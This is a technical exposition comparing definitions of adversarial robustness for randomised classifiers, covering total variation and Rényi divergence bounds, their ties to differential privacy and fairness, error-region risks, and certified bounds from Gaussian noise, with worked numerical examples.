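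If the data leave a gap between the classes, the zone can lie in it. With no inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, the gentle ramp makes no errors without an attack. But the sharp threshold then makes no errors even under attack, and a gap only slightly wider than 0.04 would be enough for that. The everywhere version requires a wider gap because it also limits how much the outputs can differ between inputs that never occur.

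### Differential privacy and individual fairness

The same inequality had appeared earlier in research on privacy. Differential privacy protects the people whose records are in a database when someone publishes results computed from it. The computation includes random noise so that changing one record changes the probability of any set of results by a factor of at most e^ε. The maximum log ratio between the two output distributions, which is their Rényi divergence with β = ∞, is therefore at most ε.

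*Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics* (Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues, 2013) extended differential privacy from databases that differ in one record to inputs with any measure of distance between them. A person could add noise to a reported location so that nearby places are hard to tell apart and distant ones are easier to distinguish. If the inputs are images and the distance is a norm, the definition becomes a condition on a randomised classifier.

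In *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Yger and colleagues compared their 2019 definition with Rényi differential privacy, which Ilya Mironov introduced in 2017 and which uses a Rényi divergence of any order. The two conditions are equivalent when γ = 0, except that the robustness condition has to hold only for almost every input drawn from the data distribution. This follows directly from the definitions. The 2021 version of the robustness definition covers every input, which makes the two conditions identical.

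The equivalence concerns the form of the guarantee and does not mean that a robust classifier protects its training data. The "database" here is the image that the classifier receives, and the "records" are its pixels. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, who first connected the two fields in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), stress that their method is completely different from using differential privacy to protect a training set. Pinot, Yger and colleagues suggest that noise designed for privacy could still defend classifiers, and that tools for testing robustness could help to test privacy.

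Lecuyer and colleagues use a form of differential privacy with a second parameter:

P[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[A(x′) ∈ S] + δ for every set S of outputs.

Here A is the randomised computation and δ is an extra amount by which the probabilities may differ. Unlike γ, δ does not exempt any inputs. If ε = 0, the inequality means that the total variation distance is at most δ, so the total variation version of the robustness definition is also a kind of differential privacy.

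Their defence, PixelDP, adds noise inside a neural network, averages each label's score over that noise, and reports the label with the highest average. Lecuyer and colleagues estimate the averages from repeated runs and allow for estimation error. The privacy inequality limits how much each average can change, which gives a test of whether the top label must stay on top. With δ = 0, the highest average must be more than e^(2ε) times the second-highest. Averages of 0.70 and 0.20 pass if ε is below about 0.63.

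They first prove this for perturbations of size 1, then extend it to larger ones using group privacy, which applies the bound repeatedly along a chain of inputs, much like the argument for the transition zone. When δ = 0, each step multiplies the bound by e^ε, so L steps give a factor of e^(Lε).

Lecuyer and colleagues therefore use the bound on distributions to prove robustness, which they still define as f(x) = f(x′), where f is the final, averaged classifier. Pinot and colleagues instead define robustness as the bound itself. This supports a different claim, because a bound on probabilities does not guarantee that any particular label stays the same. The meta-review of Pinot and colleagues' 2019 NeurIPS paper strongly urged them to separate their probabilistic guarantees from certified ones.

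*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), a paper on randomised smoothing, also defines robustness as equality: f(x′) = f(x) for every allowed perturbation. It then uses Gaussian noise to bound the averaged score at the perturbed input by a function of the score at the original, and vice versa.

The closest precedent for the everywhere version comes from research on fairness. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, considered classifiers that decide, for example, which credit-card offer a person sees. They wanted similar people to receive similar treatment. Their condition is

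D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every two people x and y,

where M(x) is a probability distribution over outcomes and d measures how similar two people are for the task. They use total variation distance or the maximum log ratio for D, and they show that differential privacy is a special case. In their condition the permitted difference grows with the distance, whereas Pinot and colleagues allow the same ε for every pair within the budget.

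An attack budget is usually a simple norm, but the fairness condition requires a measure of which people are relevantly alike. Dwork and colleagues consider justifying such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their approach.

In their advertising example, the assignment of people to categories also has to be random to satisfy the condition, since a fixed cut-off would treat two nearly identical people on either side of it differently. They point out that a classifier can always satisfy the condition by giving everyone the same distribution over outcomes, so they look for the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy it. For a finite set of people and outcomes, this is a linear program, which can be solved efficiently.

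Dwork and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error of any classifier that satisfies their condition. The bound grows with the doubling dimension of the set of people, which measures how quickly the number of small regions needed to cover a larger one increases as those regions shrink.

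## Error regions when the answer is random

Unlike the divergence bound, the error-region definition uses the ground truth, comparing h(x′) with the correct label c(x′). We can extend it to a randomised classifier by treating the correct label as a distribution with all its mass on c(x′) and measuring how far m(x′) is from that distribution.

### Distance from the truth

Let q(x′) be the probability that the classifier labels x′ correctly, and let e(x′) = 1 − q(x′) be its error probability. The total variation distance between m(x′) and the truth is e(x′). The event "the label is c(x′)" has probability 1 under the truth and 1 − e(x′) under the classifier, a difference of e(x′). No other event gives a larger difference, because the classifier assigns total probability only e(x′) to wrong labels.

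In the three-label example, m(x) = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), m(x′) = (0.62, 0.26, 0.12) and the first label is correct at both inputs. The distance is 0.30 at x and 0.38 at x′. Both values equal the loss that Pinot and colleagues define.

Rényi divergence depends on which distribution comes first. For two distributions p and p′ over the labels, the divergence of order β is

D_β(p, p′) = 1/(β − 1) · log Σ p′ₖ (pₖ / p′ₖ)^β.

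Put the truth first and m(x′) second. Every term except the one for the correct label is then zero, and the formula becomes

1/(β − 1) · log q(x′)^(1 − β) = −log q(x′).

The order β cancels, so the Rényi divergence from the truth to m(x′) is the same for every β. In the example it is 0.36 at x and 0.48 at x′. For β = 1 it is the cross-entropy loss, which is widely used to train classifiers.

With m(x′) first and the truth second, the formula divides by zero at every wrong label the classifier might give, so the result is infinite unless the classifier is certain to give the right label. A classifier that is right 99.9% of the time scores the same as one that is right 1% of the time, so only putting the truth first is useful.

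Since −log(1 − e) increases with e, a limit of ε on the total variation distance allows the same inputs as a limit of −log(1 − ε) on the Rényi divergence. The choice of divergence therefore doesn't affect which error regions we can define, but it matters when we compare m(x) with m(x′).

### A threshold or an average

There are two natural ways to turn e(x′) into a risk. The first uses a thresholded error region, the set of inputs where the probability of error exceeds ε:

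Risk_ER(r, ε) = P[ e(x′) > ε for some x′ within distance r of x ].

The second averages the worst error that the attacker can reach:

Risk_ER(r) = E[ sup e(x′) ], with the supremum over all x′ within distance r of x.

Both risks are adapted from published definitions. The thresholded risk is the 2019 prediction-change risk of Pinot and colleagues, with m(x) replaced by the truth at x′. The expected risk follows a remark by Diochnos and colleagues that their definitions extend directly to any loss function. If m is deterministic, e(x′) is always 0 or 1, and both risks reduce to the ordinary error-region risk for any ε below 1.

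The expected risk differs from the adversarial risk R_adv only in that it labels the perturbed input x′ with c(x′) instead of c(x). Published work on randomised classifiers often uses c(x). *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) does so, and Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues state in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023) that they use the corrupted-instance risk, not the error-region risk.

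The thresholded risk needs a choice of ε, but averaging it over all values of ε from 0 to 1 gives the expected risk. Fix an input x and let s be the supremum of e(x′) within the budget. Some x′ has an error above ε exactly when s > ε. As ε runs from 0 to 1, this is true for a share s of the values. Taking the expectation over x gives

∫₀¹ Risk_ER(r, ε) dε = E[s] = Risk_ER(r).

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove a related result for two labels and the corrupted-instance risk. They replace the randomised classifier with a family of deterministic ones, each of which outputs 1 when the probability of label 1 exceeds a threshold α. Their average adversarial risk over α is at most the risk of the randomised classifier. The two are equal if the probability varies continuously with the input or takes finitely many values.

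In the one-dimensional example, the true boundary is at 0.5 and the budget is r = 0.02. The gentle ramp has an error of 0.5 at the boundary, falling to 0 at a distance of 0.1. Its thresholded risk is 24% at ε = 0, falls linearly to 4% just below ε = 0.5, and is zero for ε ≥ 0.5. The average of this risk over ε is 7%, which equals the expected worst-case error.

| Classifier | Divergence bound, ε = 0.1 | Inputs from which an attacker can reach error above 0.1 | Expected worst-case error, judged by c(x′) | The same, judged by c(x) |
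|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp threshold at 0.5 | fails | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Steep ramp, 0.45 to 0.55 | fails | 12% | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| Gentle ramp, 0.4 to 0.6 | holds | 20% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Coin flip at every input | holds | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The two classifiers that fail the divergence bound have lower error-region risk, by either definition, than the two that satisfy it. The example is unfavourable to the bound because the inputs leave no gap around the true boundary and the sharp threshold happens to lie exactly on it.

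Averaging over ε works for risks but not for distances. The expected distance to the thresholded region is infinite whenever the region is empty, as it is for the gentle ramp at any ε of 0.5 or more. The average would therefore give infinite robustness to a classifier that makes errors.

### From the divergence bound to the error at x′

Under one assumption, a bound on the divergence does limit the error at the perturbed input. Suppose the correct label is the same at both inputs, c(x′) = c(x), and the total variation distance between m(x) and m(x′) is at most ε. Then

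e(x′) ≤ e(x) + ε.

The proof uses the definition of total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The probability that the label is wrong can therefore differ by at most ε between the two inputs. Pinot and colleagues used this argument in 2021 to bound the adversarial risk by the ordinary risk plus ε. They judge both answers by the original label, so they need no assumption about the truth at x′. Adding the assumption c(x′) = c(x), the truth proximity of Diochnos and colleagues, turns this bound into a statement about the error region.

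The triangle inequality gives the same result and makes the role of the assumption visible. The distance from m(x′) to the truth at x′ is at most the sum of three distances:

1. from m(x′) to m(x), which is at most ε;
2. from m(x) to the truth at x, which is e(x);
3. from the truth at x to the truth at x′, which is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ.

When the labels differ, the sum is at least 1 and the inequality gives no information, since no error exceeds 1.

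In the three-label example, the distance between m(x) and m(x′) is 0.08, so the error at x′ is at most 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38. The error equals this limit because the correct label lost probability and both wrong labels gained it. If we know only that the classifier satisfies the bound with ε = 0.1, the error at x′ could be as high as 0.40. The inequality is loose when probability only shifts from one wrong label to the other. For example, a move from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.70, 0.12, 0.18) also has a distance of 0.08, but the error stays at 0.30.

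An input whose error is at most a cannot reach the region with threshold a + ε, as long as the true label stays the same within the budget. With ε = 0.10, an input with an error of 0.30 is thus more than r away from any input with an error above 0.40. The guarantee depends on e(x), so it is weak wherever the classifier is already unreliable. The deterministic argument requires the initial prediction to be correct in order to connect prediction change with the error region. Here the term e(x) replaces that requirement, so the classifier can sometimes be wrong on the original input.

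For Rényi divergence a similar sum works only at β = ∞. If the maximum log ratio of m(x) to m(x′) is at most ε, the correct label keeps at least a fraction e^(−ε) of its probability, so

−log q(x′) ≤ −log q(x) + ε.

In the example, the largest ratio is 0.70/0.62, its log is 0.12, and the inequality again holds with equality. At finite orders the inequality can fail. Suppose there are two labels and the probability of the correct one falls from 0.5 to 0.01. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the first distribution to the second is about 1.6 and −log 0.5 is about 0.7. Their sum is 2.3, which is less than −log 0.01, or 4.6.

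### When the true label changes within the budget

In the one-dimensional example, the sharp threshold classifier outputs A at x = 0.49 and B at x′ = 0.51, and both outputs are correct. The total variation distance between its output distributions at these points is 1, so it violates the divergence bound for every ε below 1. Yet its error region is empty, so both error-region risks are zero for any budget and any threshold.

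The truth proximity premise fails. The classifier is right at x, so initial correctness holds, but the correct label at x′ differs from the one at x. Muthukumar and colleagues' deterministic definition of an adversarial perturbation leads to the same conclusion, because it requires the true label to stay unchanged.

Near a true boundary, the bound does more than reject the perfect classifier, since it forces every classifier that satisfies it to make errors. Let A be correct at x, let B be correct at x′, and let the two inputs be within the budget of each other. The classifier answers B at x with probability at most e(x), because B is wrong there. The bound allows this probability to rise by at most ε at x′. The correct answer at x′ therefore has probability at most e(x) + ε, which gives

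e(x) + e(x′) ≥ 1 − ε.

With ε = 0.1, the error must be at least 0.45 at one of the two inputs. The gentle ramp has an error of 0.45 at both 0.49 and 0.51, so its total error is the smallest the bound allows for this pair.

Larger budgets make the conflict worse. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* describes the extreme case for deterministic classifiers, where the attacker can reach the whole input space. A constant function then has the lowest corrupted-instance risk, while the ground truth has the lowest error-region risk. The divergence bound favours the constant function here, because it requires the output distributions at all inputs to lie within ε of each other.

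A constant answer can become optimal well before that. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates a result for two classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions centred at μ and −μ. Without an attacker, the best classifier compares x·μ with a constant that depends on how common each class is. Under attack, the best classifier first multiplies x·μ by 1 − r/‖μ‖, or by 0 if that number is negative. Once r reaches ‖μ‖, it always gives the more common label.

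How much this matters depends on how many inputs lie near a true boundary. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) uses the error-region definition because, in its learning problems, inputs have a considerable probability of lying near one. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that the corrupted-instance risk can be zero only if the distance between classes is at least twice the adversary's budget.

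One repair is to apply the divergence bound only to pairs of inputs with the same correct label. The sharp threshold then satisfies the bound with ε = 0, and e(x′) ≤ e(x) + ε still holds for every pair the bound covers. But checking the bound now requires c, which Pinot and colleagues wanted to avoid using.

Another response is to count an answer as a success for the attack only if it is wrong for both x and x′. Diochnos and colleagues attribute a deterministic condition of this kind to Suggala and colleagues. For a randomised classifier, the corresponding quantity is the probability that m(x′) gives a label that is neither c(x) nor c(x′). It equals e(x′) when c(x) and c(x′) match. With only two labels, it is zero whenever c(x) and c(x′) differ, so it excludes every error at an x′ across a class boundary from x.

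### Randomness in the perturbation or in the truth

Several recent definitions also put a tolerance on a probability of error, but the randomness comes from somewhere else. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) lists a condition called probabilistic robustness, which a deterministic classifier h satisfies at x if

P[ h(x′) ≠ y ] ≤ κ,

where y is the correct label of x, x′ is a uniformly random point within the budget, and κ is below 1/2. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) likewise measures the probability that the prediction stays the same under a random perturbation. In both cases chance picks the perturbation, whereas in an error-region risk the attacker picks it and chance only decides the label.

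The two are still connected through the randomised classifier m that adds the same uniform noise to the input of h. The probability in the condition above is e(x), the error of m at x without any attack. Probabilistic robustness of h at x with tolerance κ therefore means that x lies outside the thresholded error region of m with ε = κ. This corresponds to a budget of r = 0 for m, where there is no attacker.

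The correct label itself can also be uncertain. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) keep a deterministic classifier and a fixed label c(x), but add a distribution η(x) that describes how people label the image x. They estimate η(x) from CIFAR-10H, which has many people's labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. Their label uncertainty is 1 minus the share of people who chose c(x), plus the share who chose the most popular other label. It ranges from 0, when everyone chooses c(x), to 2, when everyone chooses the same other label. If 70% of people choose c(x), 20% choose a second label and 10% choose a third, the label uncertainty is 1 − 0.70 + 0.20 = 0.50.

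Zhang and Evans found that the error regions of leading image classifiers had much higher label uncertainty than random sets of images. So many of the errors that an attacker can exploit are on images whose labels people also disagree about, and for which truth proximity is doubtful.

If we replace the one-label truth with η(x′), the distance from m(x′) to it is no longer a probability of error. Suppose η(x′) = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). A classifier that copies these probabilities has distance 0 from η(x′) but disagrees with a randomly chosen person 46% of the time. One that always gives the first label has distance 0.30 but disagrees only 30% of the time.

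*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) avoids this problem by counting mistakes against the Bayes optimal classifier, which gives the most probable true label, rather than against the noisy label the learner observes. The attacker there injects new examples into a stream instead of perturbing existing ones, but the same choice works for error regions. If c(x′) is the most probable true label, e(x′) is again a total variation distance, and the inequalities above still hold. In the example, the classifier that copies η(x′) then has an error of 0.30, and the one that always gives the first label has an error of 0.

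## Which divergence to use, and how added noise keeps it small

The choice of divergence D determines which changes in the output distribution count as large. Total variation distance measures how much probability moves between labels, while Rényi divergence measures the ratios by which probabilities change. In the examples below, p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) is the distribution at the original input x, and q = (0.62, 0.26, 0.12) is the distribution at the perturbed input x′.

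### Total variation distance

The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that p and q give to any set S of labels:

D_TV(p, q) = max |p(S) − q(S)| = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|.

The best choice of S contains every label that is more likely under p than under q. Here that is only the first label, and the difference is 0.70 − 0.62 = 0.08. The second formula gives ½ (0.08 + 0.06 + 0.02), which is also 0.08. Both distributions add up to 1, so any probability that some labels lose goes to others, and the ½ is needed because the sum counts each shift twice.

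We can check on the example that this is also the smallest possible probability that two labels differ when they are drawn together, one from each distribution. Both labels equal k with probability at most min(pₖ, qₖ), because one equals k with probability pₖ and the other with probability qₖ. These minimums are 0.62, 0.20 and 0.10, so the labels agree with probability at most 0.92 and differ with probability at least 0.08.

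To reach 0.92, both draws can return the same label with these three probabilities. In the remaining 8% of cases, the draw at x returns the first label, and the draw at x′ returns the second (6%) or the third (2%). Each draw then has the right distribution.

A real system may change more of its answers than this minimum. Suppose that 30 of the 100 networks in the earlier example switch away from the first label between x and x′, and 22 switch to it. The number answering with the first label falls from 70 to 62, so the distance can still be 0.08, although 52 networks have changed their answers. The fraction of networks that change their answers is therefore only an upper bound on the distance.

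### Rényi divergence

To compute the Rényi divergence D_β(p, q) for an order β above 1, we raise each ratio pₖ / qₖ to the power β, average the results with weights qₖ, take the natural logarithm and divide by β − 1. As β approaches 1, the divergence becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ). In the example this is

0.70 log(0.70/0.62) + 0.20 log(0.20/0.26) + 0.10 log(0.10/0.12) = 0.085 − 0.052 − 0.018,

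or about 0.014. As β goes to infinity, only the largest ratio matters, and the divergence becomes log max(pₖ / qₖ). The value never falls as β increases.

| Order β | D_β(p, q) | D_β(q, p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Kullback-Leibler) | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.084 | 0.142 |
| ∞ (maximum log ratio) | 0.121 | 0.262 |

The two columns differ because the divergence is not symmetric. The largest ratio is 0.70/0.62 = 1.13 with p first and 0.26/0.20 = 1.30 with q first. Higher orders give more weight to the largest ratio, so the gap between the columns widens as the order increases.

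The everywhere version of the robustness definition covers both orders, so the larger of the two values must be at most ε. In the example, ε must therefore be at least 0.262 when β = ∞. Pinot and colleagues define the maximum log ratio with an absolute value in an appendix to their 2021 preprint, so their definition always gives the larger value.

### When one rare label replaces another

Total variation distance and Rényi divergence differ most when a label is possible at one input and impossible at the other. Suppose the label distribution is (0.99, 0.01, 0) at x and (0.99, 0, 0.01) at x′. The total variation distance is 0.01, but the Rényi divergence is infinite in both directions at every order from 1 up, because each distribution gives positive probability to a label that has zero probability under the other.

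A finite Rényi bound thus requires any two inputs within the budget of each other to have the same possible labels. If the input space is connected, chaining such pairs extends this requirement to the whole space. The gentle ramp from the one-dimensional example, whose probability of answering B rises from 0 at 0.4 to 1 at 0.6, meets a total variation tolerance of 0.1. It meets no finite Rényi tolerance, because it never answers B at 0.39 but does so 5% of the time at 0.41.

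For an ensemble of 100 equally likely networks and two labels, the same requirement means that each label must come from at least one network at every input, unless all the networks give one fixed label everywhere. When both labels appear at every input, at least one network is wrong on each input, so the error rate is at least 1%.

Whether a definition should count the rare-label change as a robustness failure depends on what the labels are for. If the first label is correct, the classifier is right 99% of the time at both inputs, so a user who only counts errors is unaffected by the change. If the third label unlocks a door, the change matters a great deal, because an attacker who can submit x′ 100 times, with a fresh random draw each time, has a 63% chance of getting that label at least once, whereas submitting x would never produce it.

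Rényi divergence is a crude way to prevent this, because it does not depend on which label is dangerous. Its value also depends heavily on whether a probability is exactly zero or just very small, and no number of runs can prove that it is exactly zero. If we replace each zero with 0.0001 and take the same amount from the other rare label, the Kullback-Leibler divergence falls from infinity to 0.045.

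The infinite value makes more sense in differential privacy. If an output is possible with one database and impossible with another, an observer who sees it knows for certain that the second database was not used. An attacker on a classifier, however, usually already knows the input and wants to change the answer.

### Coherence, strength and tractability

In 2019, Pinot and colleagues proposed three criteria for choosing a divergence:

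- **Coherence** means that it suits the task. Classification compares labels that are either the same or different, whereas regression compares numbers that can be more or less close.
- **Strength** means that a bound on it implies bounds on many other divergences.
- **Tractability** means that it is practical to compute.

They judged total variation distance the most coherent and Rényi divergence the strongest, and they based their 2019 results on Rényi divergence. By 2021 they used both, and left open whether another divergence would be more appropriate.

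A 2019 paper states that total variation distance has a high computational complexity. This is true for general distributions over images, but when the probabilities of the K labels are known, computing the distance takes only K subtractions. Rényi divergence does have an advantage when the noise is independent in each pixel, because the per-pixel divergences add up to the total, whereas total variation distances do not.

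Total variation is the better choice when the divergence has to be estimated from observed labels. A label with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 runs. If it is missing from the runs at one input but appears in the runs at the other, the estimated Rényi divergence is infinite in one direction, while the estimated total variation distance barely changes.

Strength has a precise meaning. If D is never larger than some non-decreasing function φ of D′, then a classifier that meets the bound for D′ with tolerance ε meets it for D with tolerance φ(ε). For total variation and Rényi divergence of any order β ≥ 1, Pinot and colleagues give

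D_TV ≤ min{ (3/2) · (√(1 + 4D_β/9) − 1)^(1/2), (e^(D_β + 1) − 1) / (e^(D_β + 1) + 1) }.

In the example, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.014, so the first expression gives 0.084, close to the true distance of 0.08. The second gives 0.47 and is smaller than the first only when the divergence exceeds about 1.9. Distance can't be converted back to divergence, since the rare-label example has a distance of 0.01 and an infinite Rényi divergence.

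The first expression comes from an inequality for β = 1, D₁ ≥ 2D_TV² + (4/9)D_TV⁴, solved for D_TV. It extends to higher orders because Rényi divergence never falls as β increases, but the result can then be very loose. Suppose the maximum log ratio is at most ε in both directions, and let a and b be the probabilities of some event at the two inputs. Then a ≤ e^ε b and 1 − b ≤ e^ε (1 − a), and together these give

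a − b ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

For ε = 0.1 this limits the total variation distance to 0.05, whereas the general conversion gives 0.22.

Pinot and colleagues show that a bound on total variation or Rényi divergence also bounds three other distances common in machine learning.

| Distance | Definition | Value in the example | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellinger | √ Σ (√pₖ − √qₖ)² | 0.085 | √(2 D_TV), and also √D₁ |
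| Wasserstein | lowest average cost of turning p into q by moving probability between labels | depends on the costs | D_TV times the highest cost |
| Separation | max (1 − pₖ / qₖ) | 0.231 | the larger of the two maximum log ratios |

The Wasserstein distance can treat some mistakes as worse than others, as the door example requires. Suppose we place the three labels at 0, 1 and 10 on a scale of severity, and multiply each amount of probability moved by the distance between its old and new labels. The Wasserstein distance between p and q is then 0.06 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.26. For the rare-label change, it is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. If the distance between any two different labels is 1, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance.

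The supplement to the 2019 paper divides by the highest cost in its Wasserstein bound, but the inequality it uses requires multiplying by that cost, as the 2021 appendix does. The limit on the separation distance also depends on the absolute value in that appendix. In the example, the separation distance with p first is 0.231, which is above the one-sided maximum log ratio of 0.121 but below the maximum absolute log ratio of 0.262.

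### Why noise on the input is enough

Checking the divergence bound directly would mean comparing m(x) and m(x′) at every pair of nearby inputs, which is impossible for a neural network. The data processing inequality avoids this. It states that applying the same function to two random quantities cannot increase the divergence between their distributions:

D(ψ(Z), ψ(Z′)) ≤ D(Z, Z′).

Here D is the total variation distance or a Rényi divergence, and D(Z, Z′) is the divergence between the distributions of Z and Z′. Let Z be the original image plus noise, Z′ the perturbed image plus noise, and ψ a deterministic classifier h. If the distributions of the two noisy images are within ε of each other, so are the distributions of the labels h gives them.

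For total variation distance, the proof is short. The probability that the label is in a set S equals the probability that the noisy image is one that h labels with a member of S. Any difference in probability between the two label distributions is therefore also a difference between the two distributions of noisy images, so the distance between the label distributions is at most the distance between the noisy image distributions.

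*Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (Zhang and Liang, 2019) derives the Kullback-Leibler case from a chain rule. The divergence between the joint distributions of noisy image and label equals the divergence between the noisy images plus the average divergence between the labels given the image. The second term is zero because the label h assigns depends only on the noisy image. Applying the chain rule in the opposite order shows that the same joint divergence equals the divergence between the labels plus a nonnegative term, so the labels' divergence is at most that of the images. Pinot and colleagues prove the inequality for the other Rényi orders.

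Merging labels is one such function. If we merge the second and third labels, p becomes (0.70, 0.30) and q becomes (0.62, 0.38). The total variation distance stays at 0.08, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence falls from 0.0142 to 0.0140. In the rare-label example, merging the same two labels makes the distributions identical, so the divergence drops from infinity to zero.

### Gaussian noise

Suppose the system adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every number in the image. The two noisy images then have bell-shaped distributions of the same width, centred at x and x′. Let t = ‖x − x′‖ be the ℓ₂ distance between the centres.

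To find the total variation distance, we need the set of points where the first distribution has the higher density. These are the points closer to x than to x′, so the boundary is the flat surface halfway between the two, at distance t/2 from each. Noise around x stays on its own side with probability Φ(t/2σ), and noise around x′ crosses over with probability 1 − Φ(t/2σ). The difference is 2Φ(t/2σ) − 1, which grows with t. For every pair of inputs within the budget r, therefore,

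D_TV(m(x), m(x′)) ≤ 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1.

This bound is the tightest possible without information about h. If h's boundary between two labels is exactly that halfway surface, and x and x′ are r apart, the two sides of the bound are equal.

For Rényi divergence, only the position s along the line from x′ to x matters, because the noise in all other directions has the same distribution at both inputs. Put x′ at 0 and x at t. The ratio of the first density to the second is then

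exp((2st − t²) / 2σ²).

The definition asks us to raise this ratio to the power β and average it over the noise around x′, where s is Gaussian with mean 0. The average of exp(βst/σ²) is exp(β²t²/2σ²). Including the other factor, exp(−βt²/2σ²), gives exp(β(β − 1)t²/2σ²). Taking the logarithm and dividing by β − 1 leaves βt²/2σ², so

D_β(m(x), m(x′)) ≤ βr² / 2σ².

Pinot and colleagues prove both results, but the theorem stating the Rényi bound in their 2021 preprint has 2σ instead of 2σ². The proof just below it has 2σ², but the introduction to the 2022 journal version still has r²/2σ. A change of units shows that the square is necessary. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, r and σ both become 255 times larger. The classifier is the same, so the bound should not change. This holds for r²/σ², but r²/σ becomes 255 times larger. With r = σ = 0.1, the Kullback-Leibler bound is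 0.5, but the misprinted formula gives 0.05, which makes the classifier look far more robust than the theorem guarantees.

| Noise σ | Total variation bound | Kullback-Leibler bound |
|---|---|---|
| r/2 | 0.683 | 2.0 |
| r | 0.383 | 0.50 |
| 2r | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| 4r | 0.100 | 0.031 |
| 8r | 0.050 | 0.008 |

A tolerance of 0.1 in total variation thus requires noise about four times as large as the budget. Converting the Kullback-Leibler bound to total variation gives a weaker bound than the direct formula. At σ = r, it gives 0.487 instead of 0.383.

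The bounds hold for any classifier h, so they describe the worst case, and the actual divergence is often much smaller. For example, suppose there are two labels with a flat boundary between them, x lies 3σ from the boundary, and the attacker moves x by σ towards it. The probability of the original label falls from 0.9987 to 0.9772, so the total variation distance is 0.021, while the bound for σ = r is 0.383.

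### What each bound says about a label's probability

Both Gaussian bounds come from the same noise, but they are useful for different labels. A total variation bound limits every label's rise to ε, however rare the label was. A Rényi bound limits the rise through

P[label at x′] ≤ (e^ε · P[label at x])^((β − 1)/β),

a property that Pinot and colleagues take from earlier work in cryptography. For Gaussian noise we can compare both with the exact limit, Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ), where q is now the label's probability at x. The table uses σ = r and chooses the best order β for each q.

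| Probability at x | Highest possible at x′ | Total variation limit | Rényi limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.092 | 0.393 | 0.126 (β ≈ 3) |
| 0.30 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.859 (β ≈ 1.6) |

Rényi divergence controls the probabilities of rare labels much better than total variation does, but total variation is better for labels of moderate probability. The full curve gives the highest possible probability at x′ for each probability at x, and neither divergence replaces it. Pinot and colleagues mention such curves as a more general alternative and connect them with randomised smoothing and a variant of differential privacy, but their definition uses the single number ε.

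### Attacks that change every pixel

The Gaussian bounds depend on the ℓ₂ size of the perturbation and not directly on the number of pixels. This changes if the budget is an ℓ∞ norm, which lets the attacker alter every number by up to r. Zhang and Liang give the Kullback-Leibler bound for this case,

nq r² / 2σ²,

for an image with n pixels and q colour channels. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has nq = 3,072. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by 8/255, the total ℓ₂ change can reach 1.74. With σ = 0.5 the Kullback-Leibler bound is then about 6 and the total variation bound is 0.92, so neither is much use. Reducing the total variation bound to 0.1 would take noise with a standard deviation of 6.9, about seven times the difference between black and white.

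To reduce the divergence before classification, Zhang and Liang add Gaussian noise to each pixel and then replace the pixel with the nearest of a few representative colours, which they call cluster centres. By the data processing inequality, the replacement cannot increase the divergence, and it can greatly reduce the divergence for pixels near a centre.

For a single grey pixel with centres at 0 and 1, noise of σ = 0.2 and an attacker who can change the pixel by 0.1, the Kullback-Leibler divergence before rounding is 0.125. If the attacker moves the pixel from 0 to 0.1, the chance of rounding to 1 rises only from 0.6% to 2.3%, and rounding reduces the divergence to 0.009. If the attacker moves it from 0.45 to 0.55, the chance rises from 40% to 60%, and the divergence falls only to 0.079. The method therefore works best on images whose pixels cluster around a few colours. Zhang and Liang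 found such clustering in the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of ImageNet.

When the system chooses the centres from the image, the attacker can influence them too, which increases the bound. Zhang and Liang pick s pixels at random, add noise of standard deviation τ to them and select the centres from the result, which adds sqr²/2τ² to the bound. The rest of the bound depends on the image x, so a small value for one image does not establish the tolerance for every image.

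### Noise inside the network

If the system adds noise after the first i layers instead of at the input, the remaining layers cannot increase the divergence, by the data processing inequality. However, the first i layers may magnify the perturbation before the noise is added.

Pinot and colleagues measure this effect with the sensitivity of the first layers,

Δ = sup ‖ψ(x) − ψ(x′)‖ over all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r,

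where ψ(x) is the output of the first i layers. The two norms may be different. For independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and with the output of ψ measured in the ℓ₂ norm, their 2019 theorem gives

D_β(m(x), m(x′)) ≤ βΔ² / 2σ².

If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, σ² becomes the smallest variance in any direction, since the perturbation might point that way. Noise on the input is the special case in which ψ is the identity and Δ = r. The ℓ∞ bound follows from the same formula, because an ℓ∞ budget of r allows an ℓ₂ change of up to r√d in an image of d numbers, so Δ² = dr².

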